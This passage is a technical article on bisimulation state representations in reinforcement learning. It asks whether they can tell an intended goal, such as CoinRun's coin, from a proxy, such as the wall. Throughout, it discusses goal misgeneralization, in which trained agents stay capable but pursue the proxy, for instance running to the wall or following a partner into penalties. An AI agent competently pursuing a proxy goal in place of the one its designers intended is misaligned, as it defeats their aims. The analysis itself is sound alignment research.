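# Reward dependence of bisimulation representations and whether they can separate intended goals from proxy goals

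## What bisimulation merges, and what a proxy goal is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An agent that works from camera images or game screens has to compress thousands of pixel values into a much shorter description. Bisimulation is one rule for doing this. It gives two situations the same description if they bring the same reward and lead to situations that also share a description. For a self-driving car, the description would then leave out the shapes of the clouds but keep the position of the car ahead.

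The rule uses the training reward to determine which features are relevant. This causes a problem when the feature the designer cares about always occurs together with another feature during training, because the rewards are then consistent with pursuing either one. Agents trained in such conditions have sometimes pursued the wrong feature later, with their skills intact. This raises the question of whether a representation built from reward could distinguish the two features.

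### States, encoders and abstractions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R(s,a), and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy.

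*A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2019) defines a state abstraction as a function from the states of the environment to a typically much smaller set of abstract states. An encoder, usually a neural network, does the same job for images by mapping each observation to a representation, here a short list of numbers. If an encoder gives two observations the same numbers, a policy that reads only those numbers must treat them alike, however long it trains.

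### The bisimulation relation

Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted bisimulation to MDPs in 2003 from concurrency theory, the study of interacting processes in computer science. In the form that Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives to their definition, a grouping of states is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions:

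- Reward: R(s,a) = R(t,a) for every action a.
- Transitions: for every action a and every group G, the total probability of landing somewhere in G is the same from s as from t.

The transition condition concerns groups of states, so s and t may lead to quite different states as long as those states belong to the same group.

Many groupings of the same MDP can pass this test. The identity relation, which puts each state in a group of its own, always passes, because the conditions then only compare a state with itself. It merges nothing. An encoder that kept every pixel would therefore satisfy the definition, and the bare statement that a representation "is a bisimulation" carries no information about what it discards. People who say that bisimulation removes irrelevant detail have the coarsest bisimulation in mind, the one with the fewest groups, which merges everything that the two conditions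 allow. (Castro calls it the largest, since it relates the most pairs of states.)

The coarsest grouping is unique, and *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm first uses the reward, putting two states in the same block whenever their rewards agree for every action. It then uses the dynamics, splitting any block whose members differ in their chance of moving into some other block, until no block needs splitting.

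Their example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and a reward of 1 whenever A holds. The reward partition has two blocks, A and not-A. In one of these blocks, B affects the chance that A holds at the next step, so the procedure splits that block by B, even though B doesn't affect the reward directly. C affects neither A nor B, so the final partition doesn't separate states by C. The eight original states are reduced to three.

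### From a yes-or-no relation to a distance

Requiring exact equality makes bisimulation sensitive to tiny differences. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates this with four states and a single action. One state gives a small reward, and two of the others have some chance of moving to it. If those chances differ by one part in a million, the two states are not bisimilar, although a planner would lose almost nothing by treating them as one. Probabilities estimated from data will hardly ever match exactly.

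The remedy that Ferns and colleagues propose, a bisimulation metric, measures how far from bisimilar two states are. In a common notation:

d(s,t) = max over actions a of [ (1 − c) · |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + c · W(P(s,a), P(t,a)) ]

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that weights the future against the present, and the discount factor is the natural choice for it. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions. Because of the maximum, the action that separates two states most determines the distance between them.

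If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the states, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. (W is also called the Kantorovich metric or earth mover's distance, and *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists seven alternative names.) The distance the earth travels between two states is d itself, so d appears on both sides of the equation. One can solve the equation by starting with all distances at zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

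An example environment has three states (start, goal and pit), one action, and c = 0.9. The goal has reward 1 and the pit has reward 0, and the agent stays in either one once it arrives. The start has reward 0 and leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to the pit with probability 0.2.

- Goal and pit: the rewards differ by 1, which contributes 0.1. All the earth has to travel from goal to pit, so W is just d(goal, pit). The equation d = 0.1 + 0.9d gives d = 1.
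- Start and pit: the rewards are equal. Of the start's earth, 0.2 already lies on the pit, and the other 0.8 must travel from the goal over a distance of 1. So W = 0.8 and d = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- Start and goal: the rewards contribute 0.1, and 0.2 of the earth travels a distance of 1, so d = 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28.

The start has the same immediate reward as the pit, but the transition term makes it closer to the goal than to the pit.

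With the same transitions, two other reward functions group the three states differently. If the goal gives no reward, every distance falls to zero and the three states merge into one. If the start gives a reward of 1 and the other states give none, the goal and the pit merge, and the start is 0.1 away from both.

Ferns and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar in the coarsest sense, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the result to infinite state spaces. The metric therefore has no loophole like the identity relation. It also bounds differences in value. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) writes the metric with weights 1 and γ instead of 1 − c and c, which for c = γ multiplies all distances by 1/(1 − γ). In that form, the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between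 them. The bound is tight in the example with γ = 0.9, since the start is worth 7.2, the pit is worth 0, and their rescaled distance is 7.2.

### The on-policy version

The converse is false, because states of equal value can be far apart. Castro gives a pair of states from which an agent can earn the same total, but by action a in one and action b in the other. The states have the same optimal value, but the distance between them is as large as that value, because the metric compares each action in one state with the same action in the other and takes the largest difference. Computing the metric exactly is also slow, and *MICo* estimates that the computation required in practice grows with about the fifth power of the number of states.

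Castro's alternative fixes a policy π and compares only what happens under it:

d^π(s,t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · W(P^π(s), P^π(t))

R^π(s) is the average reward in s when π chooses the action, P^π(s) is the resulting next-state distribution, and W now measures transport distance using d^π. The definition no longer takes a maximum over actions. This on-policy bisimulation metric bounds differences in value under π in the same way as the original metric bounds differences in optimal value.

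The change matters for proxies because what the metric merges now depends on behaviour as well as on reward. If two states differ only in what would happen if the agent turned back, the metric merges them under a policy that never turns back. It can also separate two fully bisimilar states, if the policy picks differently rewarded actions in them, so the on-policy grouping is not simply a coarser version of the original.

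### Where the reward enters a trained encoder

Neither metric is an encoder yet. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains a network φ so that distances between its outputs approximate on-policy bisimulation distances. The agent stores its experience as it acts. Training draws a batch of stored transitions, pairs each transition i with another transition j from the same batch, and reduces this loss:

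J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂( P̂(zᵢ,aᵢ), P̂(zⱼ,aⱼ) ) )²

The first term is the distance between the representations zᵢ = φ(sᵢ) and zⱼ = φ(sⱼ), measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Training pulls this distance towards the sum of the other two terms.

The second term uses the observed rewards rᵢ and rⱼ, which the environment gave on those two occasions. If the agent reached a coin beside a wall and received 10, the stored number is 10, with no record of whether the coin or the wall produced it.

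The third term compares predicted futures. P̂ is a second network, the dynamics model, which predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. It predicts a Gaussian distribution, so the loss uses the W₂ variant of the Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. Encoder training treats the representations fed into P̂ as fixed, so the gradient flows only through the first term.

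Without differences in reward, the loss would not keep the representations apart. If every stored reward were the same, J would be zero for an encoder that mapped all observations to a single point, paired with a dynamics model that always predicted that point. This collapse in a learned encoder corresponds to the merging of the three states when the goal no longer gave a reward.

The reward also affects the encoder through policy training. DBC trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. Zhang and colleagues use the critic's errors to train the encoder as well. A trained DBC encoder may therefore represent a feature because of the critic, so experiments on the full agent do not isolate the effect of the bisimulation loss unless they control for the critic's influence.

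The loss also departs from the theory. The definitions cover all states of the MDP, but the loss averages only over pairs of transitions the agent has stored. How the encoder treats an observation unlike any of these depends on how the network generalises. The Gaussian assumption is a limitation even for observations similar to the stored ones. Castro and colleagues point out that the practical algorithm is limited to MDPs whose transitions are Gaussian. Their own distance, MICo, avoids the transport problem by averaging over independently drawn next states.

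This method is still in use. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the typical approach as minimising the squared difference between latent distance and bisimulation distance, and *PAMD* (2026) still lists DBC and MICo among the representative examples. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses the same definition, based on rewards and transitions, for agents built on language models.

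*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term, arguing that it would tie the representation to one task and that the transition term is enough to remove visual clutter. The representation then no longer depends on the training reward. But without a reward term, the recursion has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero, so the distinctions the encoder draws must come from some other part of its training.

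### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version where the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall behave and score alike.

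The coin is the intended feature here, the one the designer wants the agent to act on. The wall is a proxy feature, which coincides with the intended feature in training but can differ from it later. The wall represents a small family of proxies, such as "the right-hand end" or simply "rightwards". A disambiguating state is one in which the intended and proxy features disagree, such as when the coin is on a ledge halfway along. The training support, which is the set of states and feature combinations that occur in training with non-zero probability, contains no disambiguating states.

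Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Langosco and colleagues define it in terms of reward functions. The agent still acts capably, but it earns little of the intended reward R because it appears to optimise a different reward R′. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is broader because it covers any learning system, and stricter because the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Both definitions are based on behaviour and do not require an inner representation of a goal.

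The competence requirement excludes failures caused by a loss of capability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated as skilfully as before but followed its partner and repeatedly incurred penalties.

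All of this can happen even when the reward is specified correctly. In the coin game, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) emphasises, the agent receives reward if and only if it collects the coin, which is the intended goal. But training lacks situations in which the correct reward and the proxy would differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. When the coin is always at the wall, practically every training level is non-distinguishing.

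These definitions concern what an agent pursues, whereas bisimulation concerns which states a representation merges. An encoder might keep both the coin and the wall while the policy that uses it still runs for the wall. If the encoder drops the coin, no policy that relies on its output could pursue a coin on a ledge. The coarsest bisimulation merges all the states its definition allows, so where the coin is always beside the wall, one of the two looks redundant. This seems to conflict with the common informal claim that bisimulation preserves every feature that predicts the training reward, which would mean that the encoder keeps both and leaves the choice to the policy. Does grouping states by reward and transitions distinguish the coin from the wall, and if it keeps only one, what determines which?

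## What the theorems say is kept and discarded

According to the theorems, whether a bisimulation keeps a feature depends on whether the feature causes reward, and much less on how well it predicts reward. In the coin game, the wall predicts reward very well because the agent always collects its 10 points next to it. But if the wall were moved and the coin left in place, the agent would still earn its points at the coin. Under the right conditions, the coarsest bisimulation therefore keeps the coin and drops the wall. Training on levels where the coin is always next to the wall violates one of those conditions.

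### Reward ancestors

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) considers a family of environments that share one underlying task but look different. An observation is a list of variables x = (x₁, …, xₖ), such as positions, speeds and colours. In a graph of these variables and the reward, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first variable's present value affects the second's value at the next step. An arrow also runs to the reward from each variable that the reward function uses. The reward ancestors are the variables from which a path of arrows leads to the reward.

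Their example is CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Both depend on how fast the cart and the pole were moving a moment earlier, so the two velocities are also reward ancestors. An encoder that discarded the velocities could predict the current reward but not future rewards.

Let S be the set of reward ancestors. By the theorem, the encoder that outputs only the variables in S satisfies both bisimulation conditions in every environment of the family. The paper calls such an encoder a model-irrelevance abstraction.

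The reward condition holds because the reward function uses only variables in S. Two observations with the same values for S therefore have the same reward.

For the transition condition, note that no arrow enters S from outside. If one did, the variable it came from would itself be a reward ancestor, and so would already belong to S. The next values of S therefore depend only on the present values of S and the action, and the transition probability splits into two factors:

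P(x′ | x, a) = f(x′ in S, x in S, a) · P(the rest of x′ | x, a)

A group consists of all observations with certain values for S, whatever their other variables are. The probability of landing in a group is a sum over all values of those other variables. In that sum the second factor adds up to 1, which leaves f, and f is the same for any two observations that agree on S. The environments differ only in the second factor, so the argument works for all of them.

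The proof needs these assumptions:

- Each observation fixes the underlying state, so nothing relevant is hidden from the agent.
- Variables affect each other only from one step to the next, and once the present observation is given, their next values are independent of each other.
- Each environment comes from an intervention on a single variable, which either sets its value or changes the rule by which it evolves. That variable must lie outside the reward ancestors. Otherwise the environments would no longer share the factor f.

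The coin's position is a reward ancestor, so whether moving the coin to a ledge breaks the last assumption depends on how one models the game. If the position is a state variable that stays constant within a level, then a level with the coin on a ledge is just another state with the same dynamics. The theorem covers it, and the encoder that keeps S still works there. Someone who knew the causal graph could write down this encoder, but the theorem doesn't show whether training would find it.

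Zhang, Lyle and colleagues warn that a single training environment may not be enough to learn the smallest valid encoder. In their example, a variable x_m has the same value in every training environment. An encoder that keeps S and x_m passes the test on all of them, because x_m never separates two observations. Now add an environment in which x_m fluctuates at random. An observation from this environment can match one from a training environment in both S and x_m, but x_m will change after the first and stay the same after the second. The larger encoder therefore fails across all the environments taken together, while the encoder that keeps only S still passes. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that S can be identified when rewards and dynamics are linear and the training environments contain enough different interventions.

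### From "enough to keep" to "all that is kept"

The ancestor theorem states that S is sufficient. In the paper that introduced DBC, Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim about minimality. Their Theorem 3 equates the clusters formed by the bisimulation metric with the reward ancestors, and they add that the features "consist of (and only consist of)" those ancestors.

They cite the ancestor theorem for support, but it proves just that keeping the ancestors gives a bisimulation. The word "only" in their claim requires the converse, which fails for bisimulations in general because the identity relation is a bisimulation that discards nothing. The converse requires the coarsest bisimulation, which the exact metric does supply.

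According to their Theorem 4, an encoder whose distances equal the bisimulation metric holds information about all the reward ancestors. In the proof, if two states differ only in a variable that is not a reward ancestor, every sequence of actions brings the same rewards from both, so the distance is zero. If they differ in a reward ancestor, present or future reward can change, and the distance "can be > 0".

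The word "can" makes the second half weaker than it may appear. Suppose a robot in a symmetrical room receives a reward that depends only on its distance from the centre. Its position is a reward ancestor, but the metric can merge a spot on the left with its mirror image on the right, in which case the encoder keeps only part of the information about position. The merged representation cannot serve a new reward for standing on the left side of the room, even though that reward has the same ancestor as the old one. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' inference that the representation will serve any new reward whose ancestors are among the old ones, as when a robot that learned to walk has to run.

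The coarsest bisimulation therefore keeps at most the reward ancestors, and sometimes less. This refutes the claim that bisimulation preserves every feature that predicts the training reward. The coarsest relation drops even a highly predictive feature if no path of arrows leads from it to the reward. Zhang and colleagues call this robustness to spurious correlations. Whether it holds for a correlation as tight as the one between the coin and the wall depends on which states exist.

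### Merging away a proxy

A lemma in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) shows how bisimulation representations depend on the reward. The paper is about learning representations without reward and uses bisimulation as a comparison. In the lemma, each state is a pair (x, e). The reward depends only on x, and the next value of x depends only on the current x and the action. The other part, e, evolves on its own. The state space contains every combination of x and e.

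The construction starts with any bisimulation, including one that separates states by e. It merges two groups whenever one contains (x, e) and the other contains (x, ē) for the same x, and continues until no such pair is split. The lemma is that the resulting partition is still a bisimulation.

- Rewards: all states within an old group brought the same reward. The two states that caused the joining share x, so their rewards agree too, and the reward is therefore constant across the joined group.
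- Transitions from states that share x: a new group that contains some x′ contains it with every possible e′. The chance of entering the group is therefore the chance of reaching one of its x′ values, because the probabilities of the various e′ add up to 1. This chance depends on x and the action, and e has no influence on it.
- Transitions from states that shared an old group: such states had equal chances of entering each old group. A new group is a union of old ones, so the chances still agree after adding them up.

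The coarsest bisimulation therefore ignores e, since otherwise the procedure would produce a coarser one. The proof requires x to evolve independently of e, but e can depend on x. For example, e could be a lamp that lights up whenever the agent comes near the coin, and the coarsest bisimulation would still discard it.

Now let x include the coin's position and let e be the wall's. This assumes that the wall never gets in the agent's way, since otherwise it would affect the agent's movement and so be a reward ancestor. If the state space contains levels with the coin and the wall in all combinations, the lemma merges levels that differ only in the wall's position. This holds however rare the disambiguating states are, because the definition of bisimulation covers every state regardless of its frequency. A trained encoder's loss, however, averages over stored transitions, so a combination that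 appears once in a million levels hardly affects it.

If the disambiguating states are missing altogether, each coin position occurs with exactly one wall position, so the procedure has no states to join that share a coin position but differ in wall position. Grouping the training states by coin position then gives the same partition as grouping them by wall position. The coarsest bisimulation therefore can't be said to keep one feature rather than the other, because a partition specifies only which states belong together, not which feature an encoder uses to tell them apart. An encoder that locates the coin and one that locates the wall can satisfy the definition equally well on the training states. Which one is learned depends on factors outside the definition, such as how easily a network can detect each object in the pixels.

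With full coverage, the representation would keep the coin only because the game rewards collecting coins. Both the ancestor theorem and the merging lemma take the reward function as given. Suppose a designer who wanted the agent to collect coins had instead rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end, believing the coin would always be there. The wall would then be a reward ancestor and the coin would be part of e. The same proofs would show that the representation discards the coin, even with every combination present and every distance computed exactly.

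### Training objectives that stop at sufficiency

Agents that learn from images cannot compute exact bisimulation metrics, and Bastankhah and colleagues point out that practical methods such as DBC do not guarantee the coarsest relation. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) say the same of their own method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*.

Their encoder turns the agent's history, meaning all its observations and actions so far, into a short latent vector. A dynamics model predicts the next latent vector from the present one and the action. A second network, the adversary, makes the same prediction but also has access to the whole history. If the adversary does better, the history must contain something useful that the latent vector has lost, and the training objective penalises the encoder for the difference. A further term rewards accurate prediction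 of the reward. Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals

C − Δ − M

where C is a constant, Δ is the information that the history holds about the reward and the next latent vector beyond what the latent vector itself holds, and M is the error of the prediction models. If perfect prediction is attainable and the training data cover all histories and actions, the best encoders induce a bisimulation.

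This formula does not penalise keeping too much information. The paper notes that neither of its main theorems implies that the encoder discards distractors, since an encoder that preserved the full history would also make Δ zero. The pressure to discard comes from a bottleneck. The encoder outputs a vector of length 1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which limits how much information gets through. The theory does not formalise this pressure. Because Gaussian noise makes every latent vector possible under every history, even if improbable, exact sufficiency would require the reward to be independent of the history. The trained encoder can therefore come close to the theorem's conditions but never meet them.

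A bottleneck is useful against a moving background, which takes up capacity and doesn't predict reward. It helps much less with a proxy. On levels where the coin and the wall always coincide, their positions carry the same information, so storing either one takes the same capacity and predicts the same rewards. The bottleneck discourages storing both but doesn't favor the coin. This reverses the usual ranking of encoders, since an encoder that wasted capacity on both positions would still have the coin's.

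Working with histories also shows that the ancestor theorem relies on its assumption that each observation determines the state. Suppose the coin is still off the screen when the wall comes into view, so that the wall is evidence about where the coin is and therefore about future reward. Two histories that differ only in the wall then lead to different reward probabilities, and even the coarsest bisimulation on histories has to separate them. A good proxy for the cause of reward therefore counts as relevant under the definition when the cause itself is hidden.

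### What the value bound covers

In the weighting with 1 − c and c, and provided that c is at least γ, the metric's guarantee about value takes the form

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t) / (1 − c)

where V* is the optimal value. In mathematical terms, V* is Lipschitz in the metric, which means that it cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance. One can prove this step by step, starting from the last reward and working backwards. If the bound already holds for the next states, then moving earth from one next-state distribution to the other changes the expected value by at most W/(1 − c). Adding the difference in immediate reward and taking the worst action gives an expression no larger than d(s,t)/(1 − c).

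Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the damage from merging states that are close but not identical. If an encoder lumps together states within a distance ε of each other, and its distances are off by at most 𝓛, then the optimal values before and after lumping differ by at most

(2ε + 2𝓛) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

The denominator makes this bound loose. With γ = c = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, and the bound allows an error of 20 when ε is 0.001, even with no learning error.

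The definition of 𝓛 is a bigger obstacle to using the bound against proxies. 𝓛 is the largest error over all pairs of states, whereas training reduces an average error over pairs the agent has stored. If the coin never appeared on a ledge in training, the data put no limit on how wrong the distances are for levels where it does.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove a bound for new environments that has a similar gap. It applies to a model that predicts the next representation. The model's error in the new environment is at most its error in the old one plus a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the representations that occur in the two. They acknowledge that the requirements are difficult to guarantee in practice. If an encoder does represent the coin, disambiguating levels produce combinations of agent and coin position that never arose before, so the bound is weakest on these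 levels, where it would be most useful.

V* is the optimal value under the reward used to define the metric. Two states at distance zero are therefore equally good by the training reward, but the bound doesn't limit how much they differ by any other standard. In the version of the game that rewards reaching the right-hand end, levels that differ only in the coin's position would be at distance zero. The bound would hold, but a designer who cared about coins could still find one of those levels much better than another.

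### When the metric follows a policy

The arguments so far rely on comparing two states under each possible action. DBC's loss instead approximates the on-policy metric, which has a weaker guarantee against irrelevant features.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, study environments whose hidden state consists of a task-relevant part s and noise ξ. The noise evolves on its own and does not affect the reward. They prove that the original metric, with its maximum over actions, puts two observations at distance zero if they differ only in ξ. For the on-policy metric they prove this under a further condition, which is that the policy must be "exo-free", meaning that its choice of action does not depend on ξ. (For MICo even this is not enough in general. It gives such pairs a distance of zero only if the policy and the transitions are both deterministic.)

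The causal graph shows why the condition is necessary. The original metric treats the action as freely set, while the on-policy metric uses the action the policy selects, which adds arrows to the action from everything the policy responds to. Suppose that training does include some levels where the coin and the wall are apart, and that the agent tends to run to the wall. If two levels have the coin in the same place but the walls at opposite ends, the agent runs left in one and right in the other, and passes the coin in only one of them. The rewards differ, so the distance between the levels is positive. An encoder that matches this distance has to represent the wall, which has become a reward ancestor through the agent's own behaviour.

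Further training may not remove the wall from the metric. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the policy keeps improving until it is optimal, the metric converges to the one for the optimal policy, so the wall drops out if that policy ignores it. But on levels where the coin and the wall coincide, an agent that runs for the wall is already optimal, so those levels provide no pressure to improve. An optimal policy may also use an irrelevant feature to break ties. If two routes are worth the same in total but one gives its reward earlier, a policy that chooses between them by the colour of the wall receives different rewards at different times, and the colour enters the metric.

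The on-policy metric can also make the opposite error and merge states that should stay separate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the reward term |R^π(s) − R^π(t)|, which compares average rewards. In their example, the policy chooses between actions a₀ and a₁ with equal probability in one state, and between a₀ and a₂ in another. In both states, a₀ gives a reward of 0 and the other action gives 1. The average reward is one half in both states, so the on-policy distance is zero even though the policy chooses between different actions in each.

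The on-policy metric could discard an intended feature early in training. Suppose an agent still moves left or right at random, and the coin is one step to its left on some levels and one step to its right on others. The agent collects the coin half the time in either case. If the levels are otherwise alike, the metric merges them, so an encoder can match it without representing the coin's position before the policy has learned to use it.

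Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose comparing rewards first and then averaging the differences. Their reward term is the expected value of |r(s,a) − r(t,b)|, where the policy draws a in state s and b in state t independently. This term is never smaller than the difference between the two states' average rewards. In their example it equals one half, so the revised distance separates the two states. They prove that this distance still bounds the difference in value under the given policy.

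However, under a random policy the revised term can be positive even when s and t are the same state, because two independent draws may give different rewards. Two observations that differ only in their background are then also a positive distance apart, so part of the guarantee that Luo and colleagues prove for policies that ignore the noise is lost. DBC's loss already has this problem, since it compares individual stored rewards, and the average of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over many draws is the revised term. The original and revised reward terms agree if the policy is deterministic, or if the rewards a random policy can draw in one state are never below those it can draw in the other.

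## Small worked examples: when a proxy is kept, dropped or left undecided

A one-step game is enough to show how the metric treats a proxy under different training conditions. The game below and its numbers are made up for illustration.

An agent stands at one end of a corridor. The intended feature c is 1 if a coin lies ahead and 0 if not. The proxy feature w is 1 if a wall stands ahead and 0 if not. Each feature is 1 half the time. The agent can go forward, for a reward that depends on the state, or stay where it is, for a reward of 0.5 in every state. The episode then ends.

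Since nothing follows the one step, the transport term of the metric is zero. Staying pays the same in every state, so it never separates two states either. This leaves the difference in the expected reward R for going forward:

d(s,t) = |R(s) − R(t)|

We write each state as a pair (c,w), so (1,0) means a coin and no wall. An encoder φ outputs one number per state, and it fits the metric exactly if |φ(s) − φ(t)| equals d(s,t) for every pair of training states.

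### A proxy that always matches the intended feature

Suppose that going forward pays c, and that every training corridor has either both a coin and a wall or neither. The training support then consists of (0,0) and (1,1), which are a distance of 1 apart. Here are three encoders and their outputs:

| State | φ = c | φ = w | φ = (c+w)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1), in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
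| (0,1), never in training | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three fit the metric exactly, and so does any other function that outputs 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). Longer training cannot rule any of them out, because the loss is already zero.

A policy trained on any of these encoders learns to go forward when the output is 1 and to stay when it is 0. It earns 0.75 on average, the maximum. In a corridor with a wall and no coin, the agent with the coin encoder stays and earns 0.5. With the wall encoder, it goes forward and earns nothing. With the averaging encoder, its choice depends on where the policy network's threshold falls between 0 and 1.

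More generally, suppose two reward functions R and R′ agree for every state and action in the training support, the transitions are the same for both, and no action leads out of the support. Then the bisimulation metrics for R and R′ agree on every pair of training states.

The proof goes round by round through the computation of the metric. At the start, all distances are zero under both rewards. If they are the same after n rounds, they are also the same after n + 1:

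- The reward terms are equal because R and R′ agree on the support.
- The transport terms are equal because all the next states lie in the support, where the distances agreed in the round before.

The distances therefore agree after every round, and so do their limits. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the theorem of Ferns and colleagues that guarantees that the limit exists. Each round reduces the largest gap between any two candidate metrics to at most γ times its size, so only one candidate can satisfy the equation. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) proves the corresponding result for the on-policy metric, so the argument above also applies to that metric, as long as the policy is the same for both rewards and never leaves the support.

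Therefore, nothing computed from the metric on training states can distinguish R from R′, including the clusters and an encoder trained to match the distances. A policy trained on that encoder cannot distinguish them either, because the rewards in its training data are also the same under R and R′. If one designer wants coins and another wants walls, both get the same agent from the same training corridors. In a corridor with a wall and no coin, that agent must fail to do what one of them wants.

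The condition that no action leads out of the support matters for the exact metric because its definition compares all actions. If an untried action did lead out, the metrics for R and R′ could assign different distances even to two training states. But the agent would have no record of what lies outside the support, so its training data would still be identical under both rewards.

### The same limit in reward learning

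Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an expert's reward from the expert's behaviour, has a well-known version of this problem. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the data only partially identify the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward leave various kinds of data unchanged. One such change is a mask, which lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions.

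The data source in their catalogue closest to ordinary reinforcement learning is the exact total reward of every possible trajectory. This data places no constraint on the reward for transitions the agent cannot reach, and it only partly determines how each total divides among the steps of a trajectory. A reinforcement learning agent observes the reward of each step, which removes the second ambiguity but not the first, the mask. The corridor has a mask on (0,1) and (1,0).

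Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object retains that ambiguity. Processing after the encoder therefore cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the data.

Such ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program that only has to imitate an expert doesn't need the expert's true reward, but one meant to find out what a person wants does. In the corridor, it makes no difference whether the agent follows coins or walls until one appears without the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the states that can occur in deployment differ greatly from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others.

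More data of the same kind doesn't help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no estimator can distinguish two rewards that generate the same distribution of data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This doesn't remove the limit, because the error measure counts each direction only as far as the data carry information about it. Suppose the candidate rewards are θ₁c + θ₂w, and c always equals w in the data. The data then determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, so they can't reveal a shift of weight from c to w. A shift in that direction contributes nothing to the measured error, which can therefore shrink to zero without establishing whether the goal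 is the coin or the wall.

The metric can detect reward differences that an observer of behaviour could not. Suppose the game gives an extra reward of 0.3 whenever there is a wall, whether the agent goes or stays. The best action in every state is unchanged, so demonstrations would not reveal the bonus. (This is an example of potential shaping, a standard way to change rewards without changing which policies are optimal.) But the metric puts (1,0) and (1,1) a distance of 0.3 apart if both occur, so a bisimulation encoder can keep a feature that no optimal decision depends on.

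Langosco and colleagues link their result to goal misgeneralization, describing it as a similar identification problem that arises even though the agent receives the true reward. The problem also affects current training of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) constructs two policies that earn full reward and behave identically on every form of prompt in training. On a form of prompt missing from training, both give the correct answer, but only one gives it in the requested format. The paper presents this as a fact about the training objective and makes no claim about which policy a particular algorithm would find.

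A second environment can resolve the ambiguity only if it rules out rewards that fit the first. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid worlds that have the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit the second fail in the first. A learner that sees demonstrations only in the second may therefore learn a reward that fails in the first, while one that sees the first gets a reward that works in both. In the coin example, a thousand new corridors with different lighting would not separate the coin from the wall, but one corridor with a wall and no coin would be enough for the exact metric to do so.

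### A proxy that matches nine times in ten

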